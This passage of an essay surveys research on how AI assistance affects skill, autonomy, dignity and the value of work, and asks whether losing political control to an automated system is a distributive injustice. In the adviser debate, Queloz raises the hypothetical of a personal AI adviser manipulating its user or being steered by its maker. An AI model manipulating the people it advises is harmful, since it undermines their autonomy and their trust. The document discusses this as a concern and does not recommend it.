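Someone who gets useful advice every day might still become worse at managing without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, better controlled experiment, some American adults solved 11 fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, and others solved them without it. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. The group that had started with the assistant solved 71% of these, and the other group solved 77%.

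The evidence that the AI group also gave up more easily is weaker. They skipped 10% of the final problems, against 7% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The first experiment found a clearer difference, 20% against 11%, but its design was flawed. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and almost everyone with an AI supplying the answers solved at least three. The final sample included 185 of 191 people from the AI group but only 120 of 163 from the other, so more of the weakest participants probably stayed in the AI group. Liu and colleagues report that the AI group also did worse and gave up more often in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

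How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use it, so the comparison was not randomised, although the two groups had similar scores beforehand. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who put in more of their own effort improved more. It also found that scores achieved with AI help overstated how well people would do without it, so employers and teachers who judge people on assisted work may overestimate their unaided ability.

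Other results suggest the harm is avoidable. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which ordinary AI help made high-school students worse at mathematics once it was taken away, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely prevented this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that restricting direct answers can prevent losses of skill, but that researchers have not yet shown it leaves people better off than having no AI.

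The best-known case from real work concerns colonoscopies. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives good reasons for caution: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

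Losing a skill does not always reduce autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think the loss matters only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Fractions are a borderline case, since someone who can't handle them will find it hard to check a loan offer. None of these experiments tested whether people get worse at deciding what they want, which is the ability most closely tied to autonomy.

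### When assistants make people more independent

AI help makes some people more independent. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, found no evidence that using an assistant harmed later performance without it. Less educated participants even did modestly better afterwards, though they still trailed the more educated ones. As in the fraction experiments, the follow-up was immediate, so it can't show whether participants learned anything lasting.

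Without an AI assistant, many disabled people would have to ask another person for help. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, has also offered AI descriptions of photographs since 2023. A blind man can use it to read a letter from his bank without showing it to a neighbour. This gives him privacy and more control over his own affairs, even if he never learns a new skill. But he may not notice if the AI misreads the balance.

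JiWoong Jang and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic workers put questions about their difficulties at work to a GPT-4 chatbot and to a human whose identity was disguised. The workers strongly preferred the chatbot, but a coach who supports autistic job-seekers thought some of its advice was questionable. The study was very small and measured preference, which is not proof of independence, as the thumbs-up data show. Still, it suggests a weakness in how Sharma and colleagues rate conversations. An autistic man who has an assistant draft every difficult message to his colleagues might get a moderate rating for action distortion, even though the drafts may allow him to say what he means.

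Users come to depend on the company that runs their assistant. The company could raise the price, withdraw the service or change the advice, and a republican political theorist would ask what control users have over these decisions.

### Who controls a personal adviser?

The philosophers Benjamin Lang and Matthieu Queloz have debated this question in *Philosophy & Technology*. In 2025 Lang proposed AI advisers that would each learn one user's values and aspirations and reason with that person about them. Queloz objected that such an adviser could become a tool for manipulating its user. He follows the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought liberal societies should prioritize preventing the worst abuses over pursuing the greatest good.

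Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that a properly built adviser would take in information only from its user, so no company or state could steer it once it was paired with that user. Outsiders could influence it only through the basic commitments it needs to work, such as rules of logic, standards of evidence and a theory of how people's values change. He admits that it would be difficult to check whether companies had followed this design.

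The theory of how values change is much more contentious than logic. Suppose a medical student has told her AI adviser for years that she wants to be a surgeon, then says that she doesn't. The adviser needs a view on whether this is a bad mood or a discovery about herself, and its maker will have supplied that view. Lang suggests that makers might disclose the theory they use, in terms non-specialists can understand. Disclosure would help, but it would not give the student any say in the theory.

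Queloz also doubts that a person and an adviser with perfect recall can reason as equals. The adviser could tell the person that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's feeling is an outlier, and she might find this hard to resist. Lang answers that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives told her the same thing, or her own diary showed the same pattern, she would be right to take it seriously.

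He is right that the 132 occasions are good evidence of what she used to want, but they don't determine what she should want now, and an autonomous person can change her mind. The thirty friends are also a better safeguard than the adviser, because they know her in different ways and will probably make different mistakes, whereas one adviser may repeat the same mistake 132 times.

Finally, Queloz worries that personal advisers would turn political problems into private ones, for example by helping an overworked nurse cope when she might otherwise have joined a union. Lang thinks this depends on the nurse, since an adviser could equally help a politically minded user understand her situation. He agrees with Queloz that preventing domination should come before helping people fulfil their aspirations, and that the public should be able to contest the norms advisers follow, though he is unsure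 how much democratic control that should involve. He opposes having an adviser press civic duties on a user who does not care about them, because the adviser would then no longer be personal.

Even if everyone had an equally good adviser, one company or ministry might still control it and decide for the whole population what counts as a genuine change of mind. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion, that the companies with the best systems could decide which positions those systems argue for, even if everybody had the same access. Users of an adviser would be less exposed to such control if they could take their records to a rival that ran a different model.

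## If incomes were equal, what would people lose without work?

A medical student who takes all her advice from an AI assistant can still become a surgeon whom patients need. But suppose AI gets so good at surgery, and at nearly all other necessary work, that nobody needs people to do it, and everyone gets an equal share of what the machines produce. Unlike the inhabitants of the managed society, people can spend their days as they like. They have no boss and no money worries, though they have lost the power to strike. Any complaint they still have must be about something other than pay that work gave them.

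### Four goods of work

Gheaus and Herzog's *The goods of work (other than money!)* lists four things people can get from work besides pay: excellence, or getting good at something and producing good results; social contribution; community, or doing things together with people on fairly equal terms; and social recognition. Few jobs offer all four. A gravedigger who works alone and gets no praise can still see that her work matters. Some bankers before the 2008 crash had skill, colleagues and prestige but contributed little to society or did harm.

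These goods are not unique to paid work. Gheaus and Herzog link them to jobs mostly because people who have to earn a living, and perhaps look after children as well, have few hours left to get good at anything else. But Gheaus and Herzog say explicitly that this applies to societies without an unconditional income. A bus driver with an equal share of AI's output and forty more free hours a week could learn the cello and join an orchestra. He might well find more excellence and community there than he did on the bus, especially since Gheaus and Herzog think the hierarchy in most companies gets in the way of community.

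Without jobs, some people would waste their time. A job gives them a reason to turn up on days when they don't feel like it, and excellence usually takes sustained effort. But many retired people and volunteers keep up their effort without a boss. Contribution and recognition are harder to replace, because both depend on other people having some use for what a person does.

### Achievement

Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that AI creates "achievement gaps" in the workplace. In an achievement gap, something good happens but no person deserves the credit. This is the reverse of the responsibility gap that philosophers had already worried about, in which a machine does harm and no person deserves the blame. A translator who spends a year on a novel can be proud of her translation.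 If software translates the novel and she only approves each page, readers may get an equally good book, but she has achieved very little.

A gap in one job does not show that people will achieve less overall, since the translator could use the year to write a novel of her own. An achievement can also still matter when a machine can do better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still admire a world champion because they care about what is difficult for humans.

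A medical researcher who spends ten years finding a cure that a machine could have found in an afternoon has done something very difficult. But if she knew about the machine, she also left patients ill for ten years so that she could find it herself. People could therefore keep the achievements they value for their difficulty, but would lose most of those that matter because somebody needs the result.

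### Being needed

That loss may be large. *Good Work*, a paper on the value of making a social contribution, criticises Gheaus and Herzog for giving too little weight to the wish to help others. It argues that, in most cases, people will want work and the self-realisation they find in it only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If so, playing in an amateur orchestra with no audience would be a poor substitute for a job.

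The political philosopher Michael Sandel uses the term "contributive justice", which Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* describes as the positive recognition of a person's contribution and role in society. Sandel thinks many working people resent how much money and prestige go to those who manage money instead of those who produce valuable goods. Equal incomes would still leave the difference in prestige.

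Still, the wish to be needed is awkward to protect, because it requires other people to have unmet needs. A good doctor is glad to be useful, but she should not be sorry when her patients recover, and nobody should keep them ill to keep her in work. If AI cures everyone, she loses her role because her patients are well. This may be sad for her, but it is hard to see who has wronged her.

Some needs would remain because only a particular person can meet them. A girl in a school play wants her father in the audience, and a better-informed spectator could not replace him. In Kant's terms, his place in her life has no price, unlike his skill as an accountant. Matan Rubin and colleagues found that people prefer sympathy from a human, which suggests that such needs are fairly common.

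On Moshe Halbertal's account of dignity, a society without work that made people superfluous would wrong them only if someone refused what they had to offer. A town that switched to electric light has not wronged its former lamplighters in this way. But if a woman offers to visit her lonely neighbours and the council turns her away because an app already talks to them, she has a stronger case that she has been wronged.

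### Arendt and the Pope on the value of work

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt predicted that automation would probably empty the factories within a few decades, and feared that this would create "a society of laborers without labor". She distinguished labour from work and action. Labour, such as cooking and cleaning, keeps people alive and has to be repeated because its products are soon used up. Work makes lasting things, such as tables and poems. Action is what people say and do among their equals, above all in politics. Arendt thought that modern societies had come to treat almost every activity as a way of making a living, and that they were about to be freed from labour after forgetting the activities that would make this freedom worth having.

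Arendt did not think toil was good for people. The Greek citizens whose politics she admired thought public life required freedom from labour, and they kept slaves to get it. Her argument is therefore an objection to a society without work only if its members can think of nothing to do but consume. Equal incomes would not prevent that, but education might. She would have been more troubled by the managed society, in which machines have taken over politics as well.

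The Catholic Church puts a higher value on work itself. In Chapter Four of *Magnifica Humanitas*, "Truth, Work, Freedom", Leo XIV discusses the value of work, the dignity of the worker, unemployment and fair pay. He also rejects an "anti-human vision" that equates a full life with having more, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks a share of the output is enough. The chapter follows two earlier encyclicals, *Rerum Novarum* (1891) and *Laborem Exercens* (1981). In *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II wrote that a person who works becomes, in a sense, "more a human being", and he called unemployment an evil in all cases. By that standard, an unemployed person with a generous income still lacks something they need.

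A commentary on the website Catholic Stand grants that these ideas are true and necessary, but objects that they are "the categories of 1891 and 1981". The criticism is fair, because fair pay and efforts to reduce unemployment help people when there are jobs, but offer little guidance to a society that has none. However, John Paul II used "work" for almost any human activity with a purpose, paid or not, so a man who nurses his wife at home is working. By that definition, the Catholic argument supports keeping people active and useful, but not necessarily employed.

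### The case for leaving work behind

In "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. People would then work only about fifteen hours a week, mainly because they would be unhappy doing nothing. Their real problem would be how to live "wisely and agreeably and well". Keynes expected this to be hard at first, because he thought most of the rich of his day, who were already free from work, had used that freedom badly. But he believed that people would learn, and would come to regard the love of money as a rather disgusting illness. Incomes have risen about as much as he predicted, but full-time employees still work more than twice the hours he expected, so his optimism about leisure remains largely untested.

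John Danaher argued in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should welcome the end of work, by which he means activity done for pay or in the hope of it. He thinks work is bad for most workers and getting worse. Employers dominate their staff, jobs are becoming less secure, the rewards are very unequal, work takes over the rest of life, and many people are unhappy in it. He believes these faults are built into the labour market, so workers cannot easily avoid them by changing jobs. An equal, unconditional income would remove the unequal rewards and let people leave work to escape the other faults, including the close digital supervision that makes some well-paid jobs degrading.

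He worries more about automation outside work. If machines also make the discoveries and solve the moral and political problems, what people do will have little connection with what happens in the world. He finds one possible answer attractive, a life centred on games in a broad sense. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Games can supply excellence, community and recognition even if nobody needs the result, so social contribution is the only one of Gheaus and Herzog's four goods that is clearly missing.

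In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a "solved world", in which technology can do practically anything physically possible. He points out that much of what people now do in their free time would become pointless too. A man who gives up his job to get fit and decorate his house might find that a pill makes him fitter than the gym does, and that a machine can predict better than he can which curtains he will like. Even bringing up his children himself might be worse for them than having machines do it.

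Bostrom replies that such a life could still contain great pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also set themselves goals, as players of games do. They would not have to invent all their goals, because some things count only if a human being does them. Nobody can send a robot to keep a promise to climb a mountain with a friend, and a family that wants to honour its ancestors may have to perform the ceremony itself. These are good examples, but most such goals would disappear if other people no longer wanted a human being to do the job.

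### The same money, with and without a job

The best test of whether work matters apart from income comes from the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. About 780,000 Rohingya fled there from Myanmar in 2017, and the law bars them from formal employment. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks. About a third were women, and 78% screened as depressed at the start. The researchers randomly assigned 149 camp blocks, with five participants in each, to one of three groups for eight weeks.

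| Group | Blocks | Weekly pay | Change in well-being index, compared with control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 33 | 50 taka ($0.60) for a short survey | n/a |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka ($5.30) for the same survey | +0.06 (could be due to chance) |
| Work | 83 | About 450 taka for three days' work | +0.21 |

The job was to walk around the block four times a day and tick boxes on a picture sheet to record what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as napping or going to the market. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told workers that aid organisations needed accurate information about refugees' lives. Workers who filled in the sheets carelessly could lose pay but not their jobs.

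The index in the last column combines seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and a sense of control over one's life. Work improved all seven, while cash clearly improved only life satisfaction. Workers were also ill on fewer days and did better on memory and arithmetic tests than people who got only cash. Work reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations compared with the control group. Hussam and colleagues found a similar difference, 0.26, at the start of the study between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not.

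At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages. Of the whole group, 97% wanted it, and 73% of those would do it for nothing. The researchers then offered these volunteers 200 taka to answer a brief survey instead, and 78% still preferred to work unpaid:

0.97 × 0.73 × 0.78 ≈ 0.55

So 55% of the workers chose to keep a clerical job over a sum of money about equal to the average participant's savings. (The paper's abstract gives 66%, which does not match its detailed results.) Some may have hoped the job would lead to other work, but certificates recording their involvement in the project made no difference to their well-being, and six weeks later the workers were no more likely than the cash group to expect a job.

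This is strong evidence that an income does not replace everything a job provides, but weaker evidence about a rich society without work, because the refugees had very little else to do. They spent about eight hours of a typical day on what the survey called leisure, such as napping or sitting idle, and they could not freely leave the camps. Hussam and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn against extrapolating from it to other places or to harder jobs. The study also lasted only eight weeks, and people may tire of the work over a longer period.

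The largest recent cash trial in the United States gives some idea of what people do when they have more choice. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who got the larger sum worked one to two hours a week less on average, and their leisure time increased more than any other use of their time. A companion study found that their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both gains had disappeared by the second. The money did not lead people to quit their jobs in large numbers, and the extra leisure did them no obvious harm. But $1,000 a month is not enough to live on, and recipients knew the payments would stop after three years, so few of them could sensibly have given up work.

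### When unemployed people retire

People who retire after a long spell of unemployment provide a different test. They have no job before or after retiring, and their income barely changes. If unemployed people are miserable because they have nothing to do, retiring should not make them happier.

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2009. The sample included 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring, and more than 2,000 who retired from a job. Average life satisfaction, rated from 0 to 10, stayed at about 7.2 when people retired from a job but rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when unemployed people retired.

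Hetschko and colleagues explain this with George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's economic theory of identity, in which people belong to social categories and suffer if they do not meet the expectations attached to them. People expect an able-bodied man of 58 to have a job, but not a pensioner. An unemployed man who retires therefore stops falling short of what is expected of him, even if his days do not change. The gain was clearest for men. After adjusting for health, income and other differences, unemployed men with no earlier spells of unemployment gained 0.41 points more on retiring than similar men who retired from a job. Women with no earlier unemployment hardly gained at all, which fits the theory if people care more about whether men have jobs.

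Retirement also ends any pressure from the job centre and replaces benefits with a secure pension. The pressure probably matters less than it seems, because for most of the period Germans could draw unemployment benefits from the age of 58 without having to accept job offers. An effect from the secure pension is harder to rule out.

Hetschko and colleagues have stated their explanation with varying confidence. In the 2011 paper, they call the failure to meet the norm "solely responsible" for the lasting loss of well-being. In a VoxEU article, they say it seems to account for most of the loss, and on a conference poster they say only that it explains the loss "at least to some extent". The poster's claim is the safest, but even that counts against the idea that people cannot be content without a job, since millions of pensioners are.

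### Idleness or a social norm?

The refugee trial gives some support to the same explanation. If work had helped by relieving boredom, the refugees who had been the most idle beforehand should have benefited most, but they did not. A fixed schedule of working days did not help either. The researchers' best clue was how people ranked their own value to their families. Among men, the ranking rose with work and fell with cash alone, while among women it rose with both. In a community that expects men to provide, a man who gets money for almost nothing may feel that he has failed, even though his family eats just as well.

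However, the norm cannot explain why workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day, even though they had the same job and standing all week. Something about doing the work seems to have helped. Hussam and colleagues also remark that the refugees could have organised a similar activity for themselves but hadn't, so it apparently mattered that someone else wanted the sheets.

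If the norm that people should work causes most of the loss, the loss might disappear once nobody works, because nobody would be falling short. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Germany, Australia and South Africa that give some reason for hope. In these studies, the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people is smaller where more people are unemployed. This may be because unemployment carries less shame there, or because people with jobs are more afraid of losing them. In the second case, the gap shrinks without the unemployed being any happier.

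The closest historical case is discouraging. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. About three-quarters of the families had nobody in work, so unemployment was normal there. The villagers still became apathetic. They had far more time to read, but library loans fell by about half, and men lost track of how they had spent the day. But the villagers were also desperately poor, and they had grown up expecting to work. Marienthal shows that the norm of working can outlast the jobs by several years, but it leaves open whether children who never expected to have a job would feel the same.

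Evidence from German pensioners cannot answer that question either, because nearly all of them had worked. Those who retired early because of unemployment needed at least fifteen years of pension insurance. They could feel that they had done their share, and other people could agree. A 30-year-old who has never been needed, and never will be, has no such past to look back on. The first generations without work would therefore probably suffer most from the old norm. Later generations might escape it but would have to find another basis for self-respect.

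To the extent that the loss comes from a norm, it is a loss of dignity in Waldron's sense, since people without jobs have a lower standing in their own eyes and other people's. A society could repair that loss by ceasing to look down on them. Losing the chance to contribute is a loss of well-being, perhaps a serious one, but it need not involve treating anyone as an object. As for autonomy, most people would probably gain more options than they lost, provided that they could still decide how to live.

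A government could try to preserve the benefits of work by inventing jobs. If it falsely told people that others needed their work, it would be deceiving them for their own good, and they would be right to feel insulted when they found out. If it told them the truth, the job would be a kind of game, which might suit some people. The government could instead reserve some useful work for human beings. That would be hard to defend in surgery, where patients' health would suffer so that surgeons could have a sense of purpose. It is easier to defend in teaching a village choir or sitting on a town council, where people may care who does the job as much as how well they do it.

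## Can the complaint be restated as one about unequal distribution?

Goods other than income can also be distributed fairly or unfairly, including seats on the town council, a say at work, a right of appeal and useful jobs. Someone who thinks justice is about distribution could therefore accept most of the complaints about the managed society and describe each as a shortage of some good that was left unequal in the equal-shares case. Critics of AI would then need a longer list of goods, but their objection would still be about distribution.

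### Adding to the list of goods

The best-known list is in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971). It consists of "primary goods", which people want whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities, the powers that go with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. A government can't hand out self-respect, but its institutions can make it easier or harder for people to believe their lives are worth something. Rawls thought self-respect was perhaps the most important primary good. In later works he added that a lack of meaningful work destroys self-respect, and he wanted society to act as an employer of last resort.

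*‘Perhaps the most important primary good’* argues that Rawls's writing contains a hidden principle about the social bases of self-respect. It requires society first to equalise each of them and then to maximise it. This principle ranks above his two famous ones, on equal liberty and the prospects of the worst off. If a say in common decisions is one of the bases of self-respect, anyone who accepts the hidden principle has to condemn the managed society, however rich its people are.

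However, Stark reports in *Rawlsian Self-Respect* that most commentators think Rawls confused two ideals of self-respect. One is a sense of one's worth as a person, and the other is confidence in one's plans and abilities. The difference matters here because an AI tutor might make a man very confident about his chess while officials at the town hall still treat him as if he doesn't matter.

Amartya Sen objected in 1979 that Rawls's goods are only means, and that people differ in what they can do with them. A wheelchair user with an average income may be unable to get around a town that others cross easily. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum later listed ten central capabilities. Three of them cover much of the complaint about AI: planning one's own life, taking part in political decisions, and living with others as a dignified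 being of equal worth. She wants everyone to reach a minimum level of each capability, and she denies that a large amount of one can make up for a lack of another.

Sen himself doubts that capabilities cover everything. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines Kim, who decides to stay at home one Sunday. If thugs order Kim to stay at home, he ends up where he wanted to be, but something has clearly gone wrong. Sen thinks a broad account of capability can cover this, because it can include Kim's ability to choose. But he doesn't think such an account can settle whether a procedure is fair. Women tend to live longer than men who get the same care, so a government that wanted to equalise the capability for a long life might give women worse care. Sen thinks this would be unfair even if it worked. So the list of goods can grow a lot and still not include the right to fair treatment.

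### Three citizens

Suppose the same three citizens could live in either of two societies. In society A, they make decisions about their common affairs by majority vote. In society B, an automated system that they cannot change or remove makes those decisions, but it doubles their incomes.

| | Income of each citizen | Each citizen's share of control | Gap between any two citizens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
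| Society A | 10 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Society B | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Within each society, everyone has the same income and the same degree of control. Someone who cares only about how people's shares compare can find nothing wrong with B, just as a lottery satisfies Kolodny's standard of equal influence. Counting control among the goods doesn't change this, because nobody in B has less of it than anyone else.

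But a principle of distribution can set a minimum instead of comparing people's shares. Suppose everyone should have at least a quarter of the control. The citizens of A have enough, those of B do not, and raising incomes in B to 2,000 would not help. Pettit combines comparison with a minimum when he says that citizens should have an *equal* and an *adequate* degree of security against other people's power. The complaint about B can therefore be restated as one about distribution, provided that "distribution" covers how much people have as well as who has more, but it can't be restated as one about inequality.

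The harder question is whether extra income can make up for lost control. Someone who thinks it can might value each citizen's position like this, where *k* is the value of having all the control:

value = income + *k* × share of control

Each citizen's position is then worth 10 + *k*/3 in A and 20 in B. The two are equal when *k* is 30, and B is better when *k* is lower. If *k* is 300, A is better for now, but B would overtake it once incomes there passed 110. However highly a person values control, a formula of this kind always gives an income at which they should hand it over, whereas with a minimum like Nussbaum's, no income is high enough.

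So whether someone calls control a good doesn't settle what they think of B. Two people who call it a good may disagree about B because one of them would sell control, and someone who refuses to call it a good may still agree with Nussbaum that B is unjust.

Rawls also opposed the sale. He gave the basic liberties priority over economic gains once a society is rich enough for people to make real use of those liberties. In 1973 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why rational people would never want to give up some political liberty for greater wealth. Rawls changed his argument in response. He based the priority of liberty on a conception of citizens as free and equal persons, rather than only on their rational interests. This comes close to Waldron's view of dignity as a standing that everyone has. The most convincing distributive objection to B therefore relies on an idea very similar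 to dignity, which it was supposed to replace.

### Is power a thing that people hold?

Iris Marion Young thought that theorists should stop adding to the list of goods to be distributed. In *Displacing the Distributive Paradigm*, the first chapter of her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, she describes an Ohio city where a large employer announces that it will close its plant. The residents laugh at talk of compensation. They need the money, but they are angry that a private company can ruin the local economy without consulting anyone. The textbook chapter *Young on Justice* attributes to her the view that distribution is a good way to think about economic justice, but that thinking only about distribution can hide domination and oppression.

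She objected in particular to treating power as a possession. A judge has power over a prisoner only because guards, clerks, lawyers and parole officers do their jobs, and many of them never meet either person. If they stopped, the judge would have no power left to redistribute. Ibrahim Diallo's dismissal worked the same way, so looking for the person who held the power would have missed most of what happened.

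Measuring power in individual shares can miss a loss of collective power. In the three-citizen example, if the other two vote at random, Ana's vote decides the result half the time. In a society of about a million voters, it would decide roughly one election in 1,250, and fewer if one side were clearly ahead. Her share of control would fall from a third to a millionth, which is almost as little as she has in B. Yet a million voters can together throw out their government, and the citizens of B cannot. Dividing that collective power by the number of citizens makes its loss look negligible, as if people in any large democracy could hand over their votes to a machine and lose almost nothing.

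A defender of distribution can reply that a vote is a right, which a person either has or lacks, and that B denies this right to everyone. That reply works, but a defender who makes it can no longer treat power as a quantity to weigh against income. Young would add that a right is a rule about what people may do in relation to one another, and so isn't a thing either.

Elizabeth Anderson's "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) criticises philosophers who thought that justice meant compensating people for bad luck. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends unlucky citizens cheques, with letters explaining why they are being compensated. In the letter to the untalented, the Board regrets that other people value their abilities so little. The letters are insulting even though everyone gets the right amount of money. Anderson concludes that equality is a relationship between citizens,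 and that money matters because people need a certain amount of it to take part as equals.

Sparks and Jayaram quote both the negative and the positive half of Anderson's theory. The negative half is that egalitarians should abolish oppression, in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others. The positive half is that they should seek a social order in which people live together in "a democratic community". Nobody in B oppresses anyone, so the negative half gives no reason to object. The positive half does, because three people who have no common decisions to make are hardly a democratic community. Relational equality therefore explains what is wrong with B only because Anderson includes democracy in it.

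### Redistribution or recognition?

Nancy Fraser and Axel Honneth debated a similar question in *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003). Fraser thinks injustice has at least two separate roots. A Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop for him has plenty of money but lacks respect. A skilled white worker who loses his job when a speculative merger closes his factory lacks money, not respect. Fraser judges both cases by "parity of participation", meaning that people can deal with one another as peers. This requires that they have enough resources to be independent and that institutions express equal respect for them.

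Honneth thinks every injustice is a failure to give people the recognition they need: care from those close to them, respect as legal persons, and esteem for what they contribute. In his view, even a dispute about wages is partly about whose work counts. Housework is his best example, because societies long refused to see it as work. He therefore explains distribution in terms of respect, which reverses the approach of Rawls's followers, who try to treat respect as a good to distribute.

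Fraser replies that the merger had nothing to do with anyone's opinion of the worker. The investors wanted a profit and probably never thought about him. She also distrusts Honneth's decision to start from people's feelings of disrespect, since a racist may feel disrespected when he loses a privilege. She seems right on both points, and her account fits automation better, because clients who replace a translator with software may still admire the translator's work as much as ever.

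Honneth accounts for B better than Fraser does. He understands legal respect as treating people as able to judge the laws they live under, and nobody in B receives that respect. B meets Fraser's standard of parity more easily, because Ana, Ben and Carla can still deal with one another as peers. Fraser later added a third kind of injustice, misrepresentation, for people who are denied a political voice. That brings her closer to objecting to B, but if parity remains the test, Ana, Ben and Carla still meet it when none of them has a voice.

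### What people will pay to keep control

If people would trade control for money, experiments might measure how much they would want for it. But people usually want control because they expect to choose well, and that benefit has to be separated from the value of deciding. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes a way to do this. Participants could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to someone else whose interests might differ. They stated the minimum effort the other person would have to make before they would hand over the decisions. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up were equally attractive to them, and each amounted to a gamble with known odds. Later, the same participants put a cash value on those gambles with no decision attached. On average, they valued the gamble that came with giving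 up control about 17% more than the one that came with keeping it, which means they had been demanding a premium to give up control.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), used a simpler method with 1,422 people online. They first found two lotteries that each participant liked equally, so that it made no practical difference who picked between them. Then they asked what the participant would pay to pick, instead of letting another person do it. The average was 5% of the lottery's expected value, but people differed a great deal:

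| Attitude to choosing | Share of participants | Average payment, as a share of expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would pay to choose for themselves | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

In a further experiment with 195 people, a coin toss replaced the other person. The average payment fell from 67 points to 33. Among the participants whose choices were most consistent, it fell to 15, which could have been chance. People apparently mind losing a choice to a coin less than losing it to another person, which fits the republican view that being subject to somebody's will matters most. But a coin has no aims and learns nothing about the person, so it is a poor stand-in for the system in B.

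Experiments with algorithms have had similar results. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), participants made hiring decisions or forecasts and could delegate them to an AI or a human. They delegated too few decisions to either, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. They seem to have disliked giving up control more than they distrusted machines. In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and only 19% preferred one that negotiated for them, although the AI that negotiated for them produced the largest gains. People who chose the adviser said that it left them in control.

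People are more willing to use an algorithm when they have the right to overrule it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) found that 45% to 86% of participants let an algorithm set their prices, and significantly more did so when they could override it. People may also want to keep some of the work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI agents to do for them, suggests that some activities are worth doing for their own sake, so a system may be more valuable if it takes over the tedious parts and leaves users the parts they want to do.

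Sometimes people are glad to give up control. In two experiments with 5,639 people, *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) offered participants a real choice between a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven. Participants passed the decision to an AI more often than to another person, partly to escape responsibility. They also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it.

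Taken at face value, these prices favour society B. Choosing A means giving up half of one's income, and even the people in the study by Freundt and colleagues who liked choosing would pay only 14% on average. But each price is for one small decision, and a person who lets an algorithm set a price today can refuse tomorrow. The citizens of B can never take their decisions back, and the popularity of an override suggests that this difference matters to people.

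A price also shows what people would accept, which may differ from what others owe them. Many voters would probably sell their vote for £50, but democracies forbid it, partly because the sale affects everyone else. If Ana and Ben vote to hand their shared affairs to the system, Carla loses her say too, including over whether to take back control. More than half of the participants would pay to choose and more than a quarter would pay not to, so no single price could suit everyone.

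### Ownership and influence

A society like B, in which nobody has control, would be rare, because someone usually owns the system or controls access to it. If Ana owns it, all three people might still receive 20, but she has all the control and the other two have none, which is an ordinary inequality. Much of the real complaint about AI concerns societies with this kind of inequality, and a distributive theory that counts power as a good can account for it.

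Unequal wealth contributes to losses of dignity and autonomy in several ways. The owners of a firm choose its software, so they decide how fast other people work. A worker with savings can refuse to wear a tracking device and look for another job, while one who is behind with the rent probably can't. Money may also buy influence over the laws that govern such systems. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions with the preferences of rich and average citizens, and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on what the government did. Critics have pointed out that the two groups agreed on about nine questions in ten, and that on the rest the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle class. The effect of wealth on politics is probably real but smaller than the headlines suggested.

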